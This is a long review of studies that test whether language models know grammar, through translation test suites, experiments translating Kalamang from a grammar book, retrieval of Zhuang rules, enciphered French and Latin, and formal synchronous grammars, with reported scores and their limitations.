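Professional linguists wrote the M-GATE sentences and checked one another's work, so the test avoids the worst fault of the Luxembourgish one. Burkert and colleagues still found only a moderate correlation between how well models translated and how well they detected errors, and some models were much better at one than the other.

Their translation score is also limited, because it can't show whether the model's own sentences were grammatical. A model translates an English text into another language, such as Finnish, and then back into English, and a panel of three language models compares the two English versions. This shows whether the meaning survived, but little about the Finnish. A model that wrote "talossä" for "talossa" would have no trouble translating its own mistake back as "in the house", and its score would not drop.

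Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, compared languages instead of models. They used two 2024 models with 8 billion parameters each, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, so the results are history as far as the level of performance goes. For each of 18 languages they scored the models on 200 minimal pairs, using string probabilities. They then tried to predict the BLEU score for each pair of languages from the two languages' grammar scores:

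BLEU ≈ a + b × (accuracy in the source language) + c × (accuracy in the target language)

The formula accounted for 29% of the variation in Llama's translation scores and 24% in Aya's. The researchers think it did not account for more because the pairs were too easy. Both models were close to perfect on the pairs in many languages, so the grammar scores could not distinguish a language they translated fairly well from one they translated very well. The researchers also measured how strongly each model preferred the grammatical sentence, but that accounted for only 32% of the variation for Llama and 23% for Aya.

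Brinton and colleagues predicted translation quality better from a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in each language than from grammar scores. The knowledge test accounted for 74% of the variation in translation quality for Llama and 51% for Aya, although a history question in Turkish doesn't test translation and tests little Turkish grammar. Most likely all three scores depend on how much text in the language the model has seen. Burkert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between the quality of translation into a language and the logarithm of its share of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that developers commonly train models on. A common cause this strong would make translation and grammar scores rise together across languages even if neither ability depended on the other.

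### Translating the vocabulary of grammar

Some translation studies that seem to be about grammar are about terminology. *Current LLMs still cannot "talk much" about grammar modules* (Shormani and AlSohbani, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5's Arabic translations of 44 English terms from Chomskyan syntax, produced in September 2025, with human translations. It rated 11 (25%) as correct, 16 as appropriate and 17 as incorrect.

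An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the human term, so ChatGPT lost credit when it gave the right idea with an alternative in brackets, as it did for "nominative". Some errors were real. In grammar, "government" is the relation between a verb and the words whose case it determines, but ChatGPT translated it with the Arabic word for political rule. However, it received the terms one at a time without context, and "government" on its own usually means political rule.

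The experiment did not require ChatGPT to build or judge an Arabic sentence. Most native speakers of Arabic know its grammar perfectly well but would do worse than ChatGPT on this list. The result may interest students who need an Arabic linguistics glossary, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT can put an Arabic noun in the nominative.

### Sentences that are hard to translate without analysing them

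A better way to test grammar through translation is to choose sentences that come out wrong unless the translator has worked out their structure. Jurkiewicz-Rohrbacher did this in June 2024 with a Russian construction that puts two pronouns in the same case next to each other. An example is "nam im dat' bylo nečego", literally "to-us to-them to-give was nothing". It means "we had nothing to give them", but both pronouns are in the dative, so their endings don't show who would have been giving. An English translation has to make clear who gives and who receives, so it shows how the system interpreted the sentence.

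Two tendencies help a Russian reader. The pronouns often come in the same order as their verbs, and "I", "we" or "you" is more likely than "they" to be the one acting. For *Testing the Syntactic Competence of Large Language Models with a Translation Task*, Jurkiewicz-Rohrbacher collected 74 passages from the web in which the context settled the meaning, and ran them through three translation services and four chatbots. GPT-4o got 95% correct, and the other three chatbots each got 89%. DeepL scored 85%, Google Translate 74% and Yandex 66%.

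The systems were correct 98% of the time when both tendencies pointed to the right reading, about 84% when one was misleading, and 51% when both were. Six of the seven systems failed on a passage whose narrator is stranded below a group of friends who "have nothing to throw to me". The Russian puts "to-them" before "to-me", but the next words, about whether the narrator could catch hold of a rope, make the meaning clear.

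Word-for-word imitation can't explain scores of 89 or 95%, because a literal translation of these sentences would be gibberish. But the order of the pronouns would not have caused errors in a system that always worked out the structure from the context. The results fit partial, pattern-based knowledge best. They are also partly compatible with semantic imitation, since a system could have guessed from the story who was likely giving what to whom.

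The 51% comes from only seven sentences, each translated by seven systems. Jurkiewicz-Rohrbacher didn't test people either, though she doubted they would beat the best chatbot. The systems are from 2024, and newer models may have trained on the sentences and their translations, which are public, so a new test would have to account for that.

### Test suites for current translation systems

Researchers now do the same kind of testing on a larger scale at WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, where developers submit systems for comparison. Average scores there have become less informative as the systems improve. In *North Small Translate*, Kocmi, Berard and colleagues (2026) had people mark the errors one strong system made on the conference's 2024 and 2026 test sets. For widely used languages, they found the 2024 set nearly solved and the 2026 set considerably harder. WMT (2026)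 invites researchers to contribute test suites, sets of sentences that each target a particular difficulty, because a system can make serious errors and still get a good average score.

*Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025* (Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of the leading systems from the 2025 conference on such a suite, with 465 items covering 55 phenomena. Hand-written rules accepted or rejected the translations they recognised, and three annotators judged the rest, which made up about 45% at the start of the evaluation. Overall, the systems passed 90% of the items. Three specialised systems led with 93%, and the general-purpose models GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 passed just under 90%.

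The averages for individual phenomena are more revealing:

| Phenomenon | Items | Average of ten systems | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case required by a verb | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| Passive voice | 12 | 98% | 100% |
| Conditional sentences | 12 | 98% | 100% |
| Infinitive clauses | 12 | 96% | 100% |
| Resultatives ("skied the trail clean of snow") | 8 | 84% | 100% |
| Collocations (words that usually go together) | 9 | 81% | 89% |
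| Verbs made of several words | 12 | 71% | 92% |
| Semantic roles (who or what does what) | 11 | 50% | 64% |

The first row matters most for grammar. Russian verbs determine the case of their objects. "To see a sister" is "videt' sestru", but "to help a sister" is "pomogat' sestre", with a different ending. English nouns don't have these endings, so a system can't copy them from the source. All ten systems got all 20 items right.

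The systems had most trouble with sentences that a translator has to restructure. English allows sentences such as "The tent sleeps four", in which the subject doesn't do the sleeping, and a language that doesn't allow this needs a different construction. Manakhimova and colleagues found that the systems often kept the English word order or phrasing and produced Russian that was grammatical but stilted. They marked many of these translations as failures because they applied the standard of a university course for translators. A 90% pass rate under that standard therefore doesn't mean that a tenth of the sentences were ungrammatical.

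As in the test of Quebec French, the systems mostly got the forms right and had more trouble expressing meaning. This is nearly the opposite of what Li and colleagues describe for Luxembourgish, and it is further evidence against semantic imitation, at least in languages with a lot of text.

The annotators did find grammatical errors. Russian verbs come in pairs that differ in aspect, roughly whether the speaker presents an action as completed or ongoing. English often leaves this to the context. In translating "The teacher handed out worksheets, but I didn't get one", some systems used the verb for an ongoing action in the first half and the verb for a completed action in the second, so the events didn't fit together. Another system translated "Enjoy your meal" with a verb form that Russian never uses in that sense, and added a note wrongly calling it a common colloquial expression.

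In other places the systems supplied grammatical information that the English lacked. A Russian past-tense verb agrees with its subject in gender, so "I bought" is "kupil" for a man and "kupila" for a woman. In 2025, for the first time, systems consistently wrote "kupil(a)" where the English gave no clue to the speaker's gender, and 33 of the 42 submitted did so. They may have learned the bracketed form from questionnaires and official letters, where it is common, but to use it in the right places they must distinguish sentences that reveal the speaker's gender from those that don't.

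Some phenomena in the suite have only two or three test items, and the 50% for semantic roles comes from only 11 sentences. The annotators divided the translations among themselves, so there is no measure of how often two of them would have agreed. A system could also have earned the perfect score on case without a general rule, by learning from ordinary Russian text that "pomogat'" comes with one set of endings and "videt'" with another. Testing whether it had learned anything more general would require rare verbs, or invented ones introduced in a few example sentences.

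Other researchers have begun to build test suites around grammar. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists one on sentences whose syntax differs between English and Icelandic, and one on Korean morphology. The 2026 rules also allow contributors to have language models write and mark the items, if they describe how and avoid introducing bias. That will make it much easier to cover languages such as Luxembourgish, but a suite made this way will need a score from native speakers on the same items, which the Luxembourgish pairs lacked.

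## When a model translates from a grammar book, does it use the rules or the examples?

Models train on text in Finnish and Luxembourgish, so a model that translates well into either may be drawing on sentences it has already read. Researchers can find web text in only perhaps 1,500 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. But linguists have written a dictionary and a grammar for more than half of all languages, and a patient person can translate with those. A model that could do the same would be able to apply stated rules, which is one sense of knowing a grammar.

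### Kalamang and its one grammar book

In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues built a test of translation from a grammar book, called Machine Translation from One Book, which Sebastian Ruder describes in *True Zero-shot MT* (2024). The test uses Kalamang, a language spoken by fewer than 200 people in the Karas Islands of Indonesia. The linguist Eline Visser published its first grammar in 2022, and there is almost no other Kalamang text online. A model receives the grammar, a list of words with English translations, and 375 sentences paired with their translations, and then translates new sentences between Kalamang and English. The book and the sentence pairs come to about 133,000 tokens, according to *MiniMax-01* (2025), a developer's account of a model since evaluated on the test.

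A native speaker's translations would be an unfair standard for anyone working from a book, so the 2023 paper compared the models with Tanzer instead. Tanzer read the grammar for more than ten hours, then translated the test sentences over several weeks, looking things up in the sentence pairs and on the internet. Every model in the paper did worse than Tanzer, and Claude 2 came closest. Early in 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the entire book at once, had nearly caught up, which seemed to show that a model had learned a language from its grammar.

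Seth Aycock and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam doubted this. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, presented in 2025, they note that there were only 50 test sentences in each direction, all short and easy. A human translator can also pick up Kalamang from the test sentences while working through them. In Google's evaluation, the human learner, who isn't fluent, rated both the model's translations and the learner's own.

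### Taking the book apart

Their main objection was that a grammar book contains both explanations of rules and translated example sentences, and the One Book results don't show which the models used. So they separated the two. The examples, together with translated words and phrases from elsewhere in the text, came to about 18,000 words, and the explanations to about 81,000.

Many of the examples have a gloss, a line that gives the meaning or function of each part of each word. One example begins "bal se sorat na" ("the dog ate the fish"). Its gloss labels the two parts of "sorat" as "fish" and the object marker, so a reader can see that the ending "-at" marks the thing eaten.

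Aycock and colleagues gave different parts of the book to Gemini 1.5 Flash, the cheaper version of Google's 2024 model. They scored its translations of 100 sentences with the overlap score chrF++.

| Material in the prompt | Length (thousand tokens) | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Sentence pairs without glosses | 16 | 26.6 | 33.1 |
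| Word list only | 9 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| All examples and translated words in the book | 18 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Sentence pairs with glosses | 23 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 100 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| A few sentence pairs resembling each test sentence | 1 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The whole grammar book tripled the score for translation into Kalamang, but its glossed sentence pairs did almost as well with less than a quarter of the text. The explanations alone scored lower than a plain word list, which contains no grammar. For translation into English, the sentence pairs alone scored slightly higher than the whole book.

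The highest score for translation into Kalamang came from the shortest prompt, which contained five sentence pairs for each word of the test sentence, chosen because they had similar strings of letters. This fits Aycock and colleagues' explanation of all the results, that the score depended mostly on how many of the words in the test sentences appeared somewhere in the prompt. For translation into Kalamang, they found a correlation of 0.93 between the two. On this account, the grammar book's explanations raised the score because they happen to mention Kalamang words, and their rules contributed almost nothing.

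The researchers repeated the test with Nepali and Guarani, two languages that were probably in Gemini's training data, using about 1,000 sentences for each. The Nepali grammar book made little difference, as all four versions of the prompt scored between 41.8 and 42.6 for translation into Nepali. For translation into Guarani, the explanations lowered the score. Gemini scored 26.6 with no help, 25.8 with the book's examples, 22.2 with the whole book and 19.3 with the explanations alone.

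They also trained NLLB, a translation model from Meta with 1.3 billion parameters, on the sentence pairs from the Kalamang book, which took an hour on a single graphics processor. Without the book's grammar explanations, NLLB scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book. Into English, NLLB scored 28.6 and Gemini scored 34.4.

### Examples can teach rules too

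Gemini scored almost as well without the explanations, but it may still have used grammar. A gloss that labels "-at" as the object ending is a grammatical analysis, and adding the glosses to the sentence pairs raised the score for translation into Kalamang from 26.6 to 33.7. Some of that gain must come from vocabulary, because a gloss also translates each word, and nobody has separated the two effects.

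Even without glosses, someone who reads a thousand sentences and notices that the word for the thing eaten, seen or carried always ends in "-at" has learned a rule. Children learn most of their grammar in roughly this way. The experiment shows where the model got its information, but not whether the model learned structure from it or only copied nearby phrases. Testing that would require sentences whose structure differs from every example in the prompt.

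The scoring also makes grammar hard to measure. If a model leaves the object ending off the dog sentence and writes "bal se sor na", the standard chrF++ formula gives it about 61 out of 100 against the correct "bal se sorat na". Gemini's averages into Kalamang never rose above 44, so most of its sentences must have had wrong or missing words as well as any wrong endings. With so many vocabulary errors, a modest gain in grammar would barely change the score. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) checked overlap scores on invented languages, where every sentence has a single correct translation, and found that the scores greatly overstate how often models are right.

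The study also has more ordinary limits. Gemini 1.5 Flash was not the best model of 2024, but the researchers could not afford to run the Pro version. With 100 test sentences, a difference of about one point is not meaningful. Visser wrote the book to describe Kalamang to other linguists, and its 500 pages contain no lessons or exercises, so a model may fail to use it for the same reasons most people would. Tanzer's translations show that a determined reader can learn a good deal from these materials, although Tanzer also had the sentence pairs.

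Later studies of real languages mostly support Aycock and colleagues on the value of examples. Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, mention a 2024 study of 16 languages in which grammar books brought only modest gains. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) is about Kanuri, a language with many speakers but few digital resources. Sentence pairs helped most. A grammar book helped, but was not enough on its own. Native speakers who judged the results found that the models got the meaning right more often than the grammar. Like the Luxembourgish exam results, this could come from either semantic imitation or half-learned rules.

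### Judging and glossing Kalamang

Translation may be the wrong task for showing whether a grammar book helps. Aycock and colleagues therefore gave Gemini 1.5 Flash two tasks in which grammar matters more. In the first, it had to choose between a real Kalamang sentence and a copy with two neighbouring words swapped, two random words swapped, or all the words shuffled. Gemini scored 99% or 100% on the English versions of these tasks.

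In Kalamang the explanations again helped less than the examples, by up to 18 percentage points. The most useful addition to the examples was a set of facts about Kalamang from outside the book. They came from Grambank, a database that records, for instance, whether a language has articles and whether its subjects come before its verbs, and they raised accuracy by up to 3 points. No prompt did well when the only change to a sentence was that two neighbouring words had been swapped. None of the researchers speaks Kalamang, so they can't be sure that every altered sentence was ungrammatical.

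In the second task, Gemini had to write the glosses itself. It labelled 46.1% of the word parts correctly with the examples and the Grambank facts, 45.4% with the examples alone, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with the explanations alone. Aycock and colleagues conclude that models can use grammatical information when it comes in a suitable form and the task calls for it. The data support this only weakly, because the glossing test has 447 words, so the 0.7-point gain from adding the Grambank facts amounts to a handful of answers, and the gain in the first task was small too. Both tasks clearly show that this model got little from explanations in prose.

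### Finding the right rule

A translator with a grammar book has to find the rule that a sentence needs and then apply it. In *Read it in Two Steps*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested these steps separately for Zhuang, a language of China that current models hardly know. They collected 109 rules from two textbooks, along with 608 phrases and sentences in Zhuang and Chinese. A model needs a particular rule to translate each one correctly. One rule is that an adjective follows its noun, so "yellow hair" is "byoem henj", literally "hair yellow".

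Each test item came with a small dictionary of its words. This deals with the main weakness of the Kalamang experiment, where a rule could help merely by mentioning a useful word. Zhang and colleagues tested three open models from 2024 (two versions of Qwen 2.5 and one of Llama 3.1). The table gives their chrF++ scores, averaged over the models and both directions of translation.

| Material in the prompt | chrF++ |
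|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 |
| Dictionary | 38.0 |
| Dictionary and a random rule | 36.1 |
| Dictionary and the right rule | 60.7 |
| Dictionary and two examples of the right rule | 67.4 |
| Dictionary, the right rule and two examples of it | 75.4 |

The right rule raised the score by almost 23 points and a random rule lowered it slightly, so the models were responding to the rule's information about Zhuang. Two examples raised the score more than the rule did. Giving the models both the rule and the examples raised it 8 points above the examples alone, a gain that Aycock and colleagues looked for in Kalamang and did not find.

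Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the model can find the right rule. When Zhang and colleagues gave the models all 109 rules and asked which ones a sentence needed, the best model, with 72 billion parameters, found the right one about half the time. The Llama model found it for a third of the Zhuang sentences and fewer of the Chinese ones. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, found it for about one sentence in twenty. The rules came to only about 4,000 tokens. Visser's Kalamang grammar is about 25 times as long, and most sentences in it need several rules at once.

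Asking about one rule at a time worked far better. The largest model found the right rule for 89% of the Zhuang sentences and 85% of the Chinese ones, selecting about four rules per sentence on average. This method takes 109 questions per sentence, but they are easy to automate.

The researchers also had GPT-4o rewrite each rule as short, program-like code. For the hair example, the code has steps to find the adjective and the noun, put the noun first, and translate the rest. With the right rule in this form, the average score rose from 60.7 to 69.2. The code helped most with difficult rules, which need two or more operations, such as moving a word and adding another. In translation from Zhuang into Chinese, the largest model's score rose from 34.6 to 48.6 on difficult rules and from 65.6 to 76.3 on easy ones. The same model scored 42.6 with the full set of written rules, and 55.7 when the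 researchers wrote the rules as code and asked one question per rule.

This is good evidence that models can apply a stated rule, although in easy conditions. Most of the test items need only one rule, and the dictionary supplies every word. When the researchers tried the same thing on Kalamang, the language that started the argument, they had no complete list of the rules each sentence needs, so they supplied the passage that accompanied the sentence in the grammar book. The largest model's score rose slightly, from 34.6 to 39.2 into English and from 63.8 to 67.3 into Kalamang. A random passage did not change the scores.

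Petty and colleagues reached a compatible result in 2026. GPT-5 could follow a grammar for an invented language almost perfectly, as long as the grammar was very small.

### When someone else does the analysis

In *Reasoning over Grammar* (June 2026), Pei, Liu and colleagues gave models roughly all the rules each sentence needed, and it mostly didn't help. This suggests that finding the right rule isn't the only difficulty.

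They worked with Xibe, which about 30,000 people speak in north-west China, and Chintang, which has about 5,000 speakers in Nepal. Linguists have made a treebank for each, a collection of sentences with notes on which word depends on which and in what role. The researchers wrote 77 grammar rules for Xibe and 82 for Chintang, and linked each rule to the treebank features that show when it applies, so that a program could pick out the rules relevant to any sentence.

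Six open models from 2025 and 2026, all versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 or Google's Gemma 4, translated the sentences into English under three conditions. In the first, they had a dictionary. In the second, they also had a list of the relevant rules. In the third, they had a step-by-step guide to each sentence. The guide described each word, explained how it combined with its neighbours, quoted the rule that applied, and left blanks for the model to fill in with the meaning of each phrase, from the smallest up to the whole sentence.

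The list of rules did not consistently beat the dictionary alone, especially with the smaller models. With the smallest Gemma 4 model on Xibe, the list raised the meaning score, assigned by another language model, from 34 to 43 but lowered the overlap score from 27 to 22. The guide was much better. The table shows the meaning scores, out of 100.

| Model | Language | List of rules | Step-by-step guide |
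|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters (2026) | Chintang | 43 | 65 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion (2026) | Xibe | 60 | 63 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion (2025) | Chintang | 33 | 52 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion (2025) | Xibe | 44 | 49 |

The rules were the same in both conditions. The guide added the sentence's structure and the order in which to work through it, both taken from the linguists' annotations. So the models could put phrases together correctly once they were told which words belonged to which phrase, but they were poor at working that out themselves, which is a large part of knowing a grammar.

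Pei and colleagues then tried to teach the models to write such guides. They trained four of the smaller models on completed guides for most of the sentences in each treebank and tested them on the rest. Within a few hundred training steps, the models were producing guides in the right format and style, but they attached words to the wrong phrases and chose the wrong senses of ambiguous words. On Chintang, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 24 before training and 26 after it. With a correct guide and no training, it scored 46. Further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs, changed almost nothing.

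Copying the format of an analysis without its substance can fairly be called surface imitation, but the models were small and had little training data, with fewer than 800 sentences for Xibe and about 1,800 for Chintang. Every test was a translation into English, so the experiments measured how well the models could read Xibe and Chintang but not whether they could write them.

### Training a model to use its materials

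Pei and colleagues trained and tested their models on the same language. In the same month, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) asked in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* whether a model could learn the general skill of using a dictionary and a grammar, and then apply it to a language left out of the training.

The researchers trained two small open models, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama 3.2 family. They trained them on four varieties of Romansh, a language of Switzerland, and seven other languages with little text, such as Japhug and Ulwa. Each prompt contained dictionary entries, a few sentence pairs and two passages from a grammar book. The reward was the overlap score of the model's translation. For comparison, they trained copies of the models in the ordinary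 way, by showing them correct translations.

Ordinary training worked better on the training languages and their close relatives, but reinforcement learning worked much better on five other languages, including Kalamang. On translation from English into these five, the Qwen3 model averaged 18 out of 100 before either kind of training, 27 after reinforcement learning, and only 9 after ordinary training, which seems to have taught it to ignore the prompt. The researchers had kept the five languages out of this training, but the original model could already have read text in some of them. Guarani, for example, has enough text online for that.

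Šnajdr and colleagues removed one kind of material at a time, from both the training and the test, to see what the model had learned to use. Removing the dictionary lowered the score for translation from English into Kalamang by 8.4 points, from 34.6 to 26.3. Removing the sentence pairs lowered it by 7.3 points, and removing the grammar passages lowered it by 1.5. For translation from Kalamang into English, removing the grammar passages lowered the score by 0.2 points.

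This is a weak test of whether rules help, although it looks like it confirms Aycock and colleagues' result with newer models. The researchers picked the two grammar passages by matching strings of letters with the test sentence. In the Zhuang study, a search by matching words put the right rule among its first five results only 42% of the time when translating from Zhuang and 27% when translating from Chinese. Most of the passages in the Kalamang prompts were therefore probably about something other than the rule needed. The reward may also have discouraged the model from learning grammar, since it gave more points for the right words than for the right endings.

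### Kalamang results from 2026

In July 2026, Ravikumar and colleagues published the most recent Kalamang scores, for translating 500 Kalamang sentences from Visser's book into English. Without any materials, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (late 2025) scored 12.0 in chrF++ and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (earlier that year) scored 11.3. Models from 2024 had scored about the same on an easier and smaller test set, so newer models have evidently not learned Kalamang from the web since then.

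The researchers then gave Gemini 2.5 Flash material from the book. It scored 25.3 with rules that they had extracted and rewritten in a fixed format, and 27.8 with whole sections of the book. They did not run GPT-5.2 with the book, so these results don't show what the strongest current models could do with it. Part of the gain may again come from vocabulary, because a rule about an ending usually includes the ending itself and often a word or two that takes it.

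The same method did little for two other languages. On Tuatschin, a variety of Romansh, Gemini scored 22.3 without help, 21.5 with rules and 23.5 with sections. On Mandan, a critically endangered language of North Dakota, it scored 10.5, 9.8 and 11.2 under the same conditions. Ravikumar and colleagues suggest that a grammar book helps most when the model has no prior knowledge of the language. That may be true of Tuatschin, since Gemini could draw on other Romansh text, but it can't explain Mandan, because Gemini had no more prior knowledge of Mandan than of Kalamang. Mandan builds long words out of many parts, and a single word can express what English says in a sentence. To translate such a word, a model has to split it into its parts and apply several rules in the right order. The Zhuang and Chintang experiments suggest that models still struggle unless someone does these steps for them.

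## Can models apply the rules of a language they cannot have seen?

The translated examples in the Kalamang grammar made it hard to tell whether models had used its rules. Tests on real languages raise another doubt, because nobody knows exactly what a model's training data contains, and it may include the language or a relative of it. Some researchers therefore invent languages to test models on.

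### Why real languages leave a doubt

A language that is absent from the web usually shares words or structures with languages that are on it, through common ancestry or borrowing. Models also use what they already know. *Can LLMs Generate and Solve Linguistic Olympiad Puzzles?* (2025) describes a puzzle in which contestants work out the Georgian alphabet by matching place names in Georgian script with their English equivalents. The Georgian name for the country, read letter by letter, is "Sakartvelo". OpenAI's o1 (2024) answered "Georgia", which is the right translation but can't be worked out from the letters. The researchers concluded that o1 had drawn on its knowledge of Georgian.

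Invented languages can have the same problem, because some take their vocabulary from natural languages. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 21 existing invented languages, including Esperanto and Klingon. An English speaker who has never heard of Interlingua can guess that "Tote le esseres human nasce libere e equal" is about human beings being born free and equal. The Kotava version begins "Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf", which gives that reader no clues. When translating into English, the ten open models averaged 35 on the overlap score chrF++ for languages with borrowed vocabulary and 15 for languages with made-up vocabulary. A fair test therefore needs a language with realistic grammar and words that no model can recognise.

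### French and Latin in disguise

In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, Malik Marmonier, Rachel Bawden and Benoît Sagot enciphered French and Latin to make languages that models cannot have seen. Models can decode a simple cipher that swaps each letter for another, and strong modern encryption would scramble the endings that carry the grammar. So the researchers replaced each letter with either a single letter or a consonant and a vowel, always in the same way within one language, so that an ending that recurs in French also recurs in the disguised language. Each of the 1,400 test items had its own cipher. For half of the French items, the researchers also reversed the order of the letters, which turned suffixes into prefixes.

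The items covered 14 grammatical phenomena, with 100 items for each. Ten came from French and four from Latin, and they ranged from plural nouns to phrases such as "the broken crosses that we buried". The model translated in both directions with one of three sets of material:

- the dictionary entries it needed
- the dictionary entries and the translated examples from the relevant grammar passages
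- the dictionary entries and the whole passages, with both rules and examples

Comparing the last two shows what the rules add.

One item asks for "the large horses", which in French is "les grands chevaux". "Cheval" (horse) does not take the usual plural "-s", because most nouns in "-al" change to "-aux". In one of the disguised languages, "cheval" is "jeugzorc", "grand" is "harwde", and the plural "-s" is "-çà". To translate the phrase, a model has to:

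1. Look up "jeugzorc" and "harwde" in the dictionary.
2. Find the rule that nouns in "-rc" usually change to "-rvàt" in the plural, and check that this noun is not among the listed exceptions.
3. Apply the rule to get "jeugzorvàt".
4. Give the adjective its ordinary plural, "harwdeçà", and put the plural article, "cgçà", in front.

The correct answer is "cgçà harwdeçà jeugzorvàt". A model that used the regular plural would write "jeugzorcçà", the equivalent of "chevals", a mistake French children make.

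Marmonier and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in December 2024, so the scores are out of date. They also tested a copy they had trained further on about 5,000 examples, most with the reasoning written out. An answer had to match the reference exactly, except that misplaced French adjectives earned half marks and Latin words could come in any order. The table gives the average percentage correct when the model could reason in writing first.

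| Material in the prompt | GPT-4o-mini, into the invented language | GPT-4o-mini, into English | Trained copy, into the invented language | Trained copy, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 7.1 |
| Dictionary and examples | 1.8 | 22.8 | 1.4 | 27.1 |
| Dictionary and grammar passages | 9.5 | 32.4 | 62.9 | 61.4 |

The zeros in the top row are good evidence that the disguise worked, because a model that had recognised French would have known some of its plurals without being told. The rules clearly helped. For plural nouns alone, the untrained model scored 15% with the examples and 66% with the full passages. Aycock and colleagues, by contrast, had found almost no benefit from the explanations in the Kalamang grammar.

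That was its best result by far. Its score was 31% when a masculine adjective was added to the plural noun, and 3% when the adjective was feminine. The passages were equally long, but the dictionary lists adjectives in the masculine, so the feminine needs one more step. Some decline is inevitable as steps are added, because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. A model that got each step right 66% of the time would get all three steps right about 29% of the time (0.66³). GPT-4o-mini's score fell much further, so it was probably losing track of the steps as well as making mistakes on individual ones. It scored 8% or less on almost everything more complicated, and 3% or less on Latin.

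Training raised the scores on the French phenomena to between 76% and 98%, even though every test item had a new cipher and reworded passages. The trained copy still scored zero when given only the dictionary, so it had not simply memorised the disguised French grammar. But the researchers had left Latin out of the training, and on Latin the trained copy translated into the invented language no better than before. When it translated out of the invented language, its average on Latin fell from 10% to 1%.

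The same problem appeared within French. One rule in the test makes a past participle agree with an earlier noun, as in "les croix que nous avons choisies" ("the crosses that we chose"), where "choisies" has a feminine plural ending because "croix" is feminine plural. At one stage of training, the model scored 94% on plural nouns with masculine adjectives and 48% on participle agreement, but only 9% on phrases that needed both. Training on such phrases raised that score to 82%. The model had learned particular combinations of rules but could not yet combine rules it had practised separately, as the pattern-based account predicts.

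These results come from a single small model, and the researchers made the task easier by supplying exactly the dictionary entries and passages that each item needed. The Zhuang study found that picking out the right rule is often the harder part.

### Translating with a formal grammar

Petty and colleagues, writing in April 2026, removed the ambiguity of prose by giving models a synchronous context-free grammar. This is a set of rules that builds sentences in two languages at once. Each rule names a type of phrase and gives two ways of building it, one for each language. They illustrate it with a five-rule grammar for a scrap of English and Japanese, where S is a sentence, NP a noun phrase, VP a verb phrase and VB a verb:

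```
S  → ⟨ NP VP ,  NP VP ⟩
VP → ⟨ VB NP ,  NP VB ⟩
NP → ⟨ I ,  watashi wa ⟩
NP → ⟨ the box ,  hako wo ⟩
VB → ⟨ open ,  akemasu ⟩
```

To build a pair of sentences, start with S and keep replacing the symbols, using the left half of each rule for English and the right half for Japanese:

1. The S rule gives "NP VP" in both languages.
2. The first NP becomes "I" and "watashi wa".
3. The VP rule gives "VB NP" in English but "NP VB" in Japanese, so the verb and its object change places.
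4. Filling in the verb and the object gives "I open the box" and "watashi wa hako wo akemasu".

A translator has to work backwards from the English sentence to the rules that built it, then apply the other half of each.

Petty and colleagues generated grammars of this kind with made-up words in both languages. In a sample they print, the sentence to translate is "sirlob rofxew livhuj", a name followed by a verb and another name. The second language puts the object first and the subject last, so the translation is "vacfaq tuvrol zatpuj". Translating word by word gives "zatpuj tuvrol vacfaq", which is grammatical but swaps the subject and object. The prompts contained no translated examples, so a model had to work out the words and their order from the rules.

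They tested three OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano) and three versions of Google's Gemma 3, all from 2025. The two smallest Gemma models almost never produced a correct translation. The table shows how often the other four translated correctly when the verb had to move from the middle of the sentence to the end.

| Rules in the grammar | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-nano | Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters |
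|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 97% | 98% | 5% | 0% |
| 117 | 98% | 95% | 3% | 0% |
| 837 | 91% | 58% | 1% | 0% |
| 4,037 | 75% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 8,037 | 49% | 1% | 0% | not tested |

Longer sentences were also harder. On average across all these grammars, GPT-5 correctly translated 95% of sentences about five words long and 73% of those about 36 words long.

"Grammar size" here mostly means vocabulary. The printed sample has 57 rules, of which 26 describe phrases and 31 pair one word with another. The sizes of the other grammars suggest that they grew by adding words while the phrase rules stayed the same. If so, the fall from 97% to 49% shows that GPT-5 had trouble finding words in a very long list, and is little evidence of how many syntax rules it could handle.

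### Which parts of the grammar caused trouble?

Differences in word order between the two languages had little effect on GPT-5's scores. Petty and colleagues gave the first language the English order, with the verb between subject and object, and varied the order in the second. With 46 rules, GPT-5 scored 100% when the order stayed the same, 96% when the verb came last, and 98% when the object came first and the subject last, an order found in fewer than 1% of the world's languages. With 8,026 rules, the scores for the same three orders fell to 25%, 21% and 21%.

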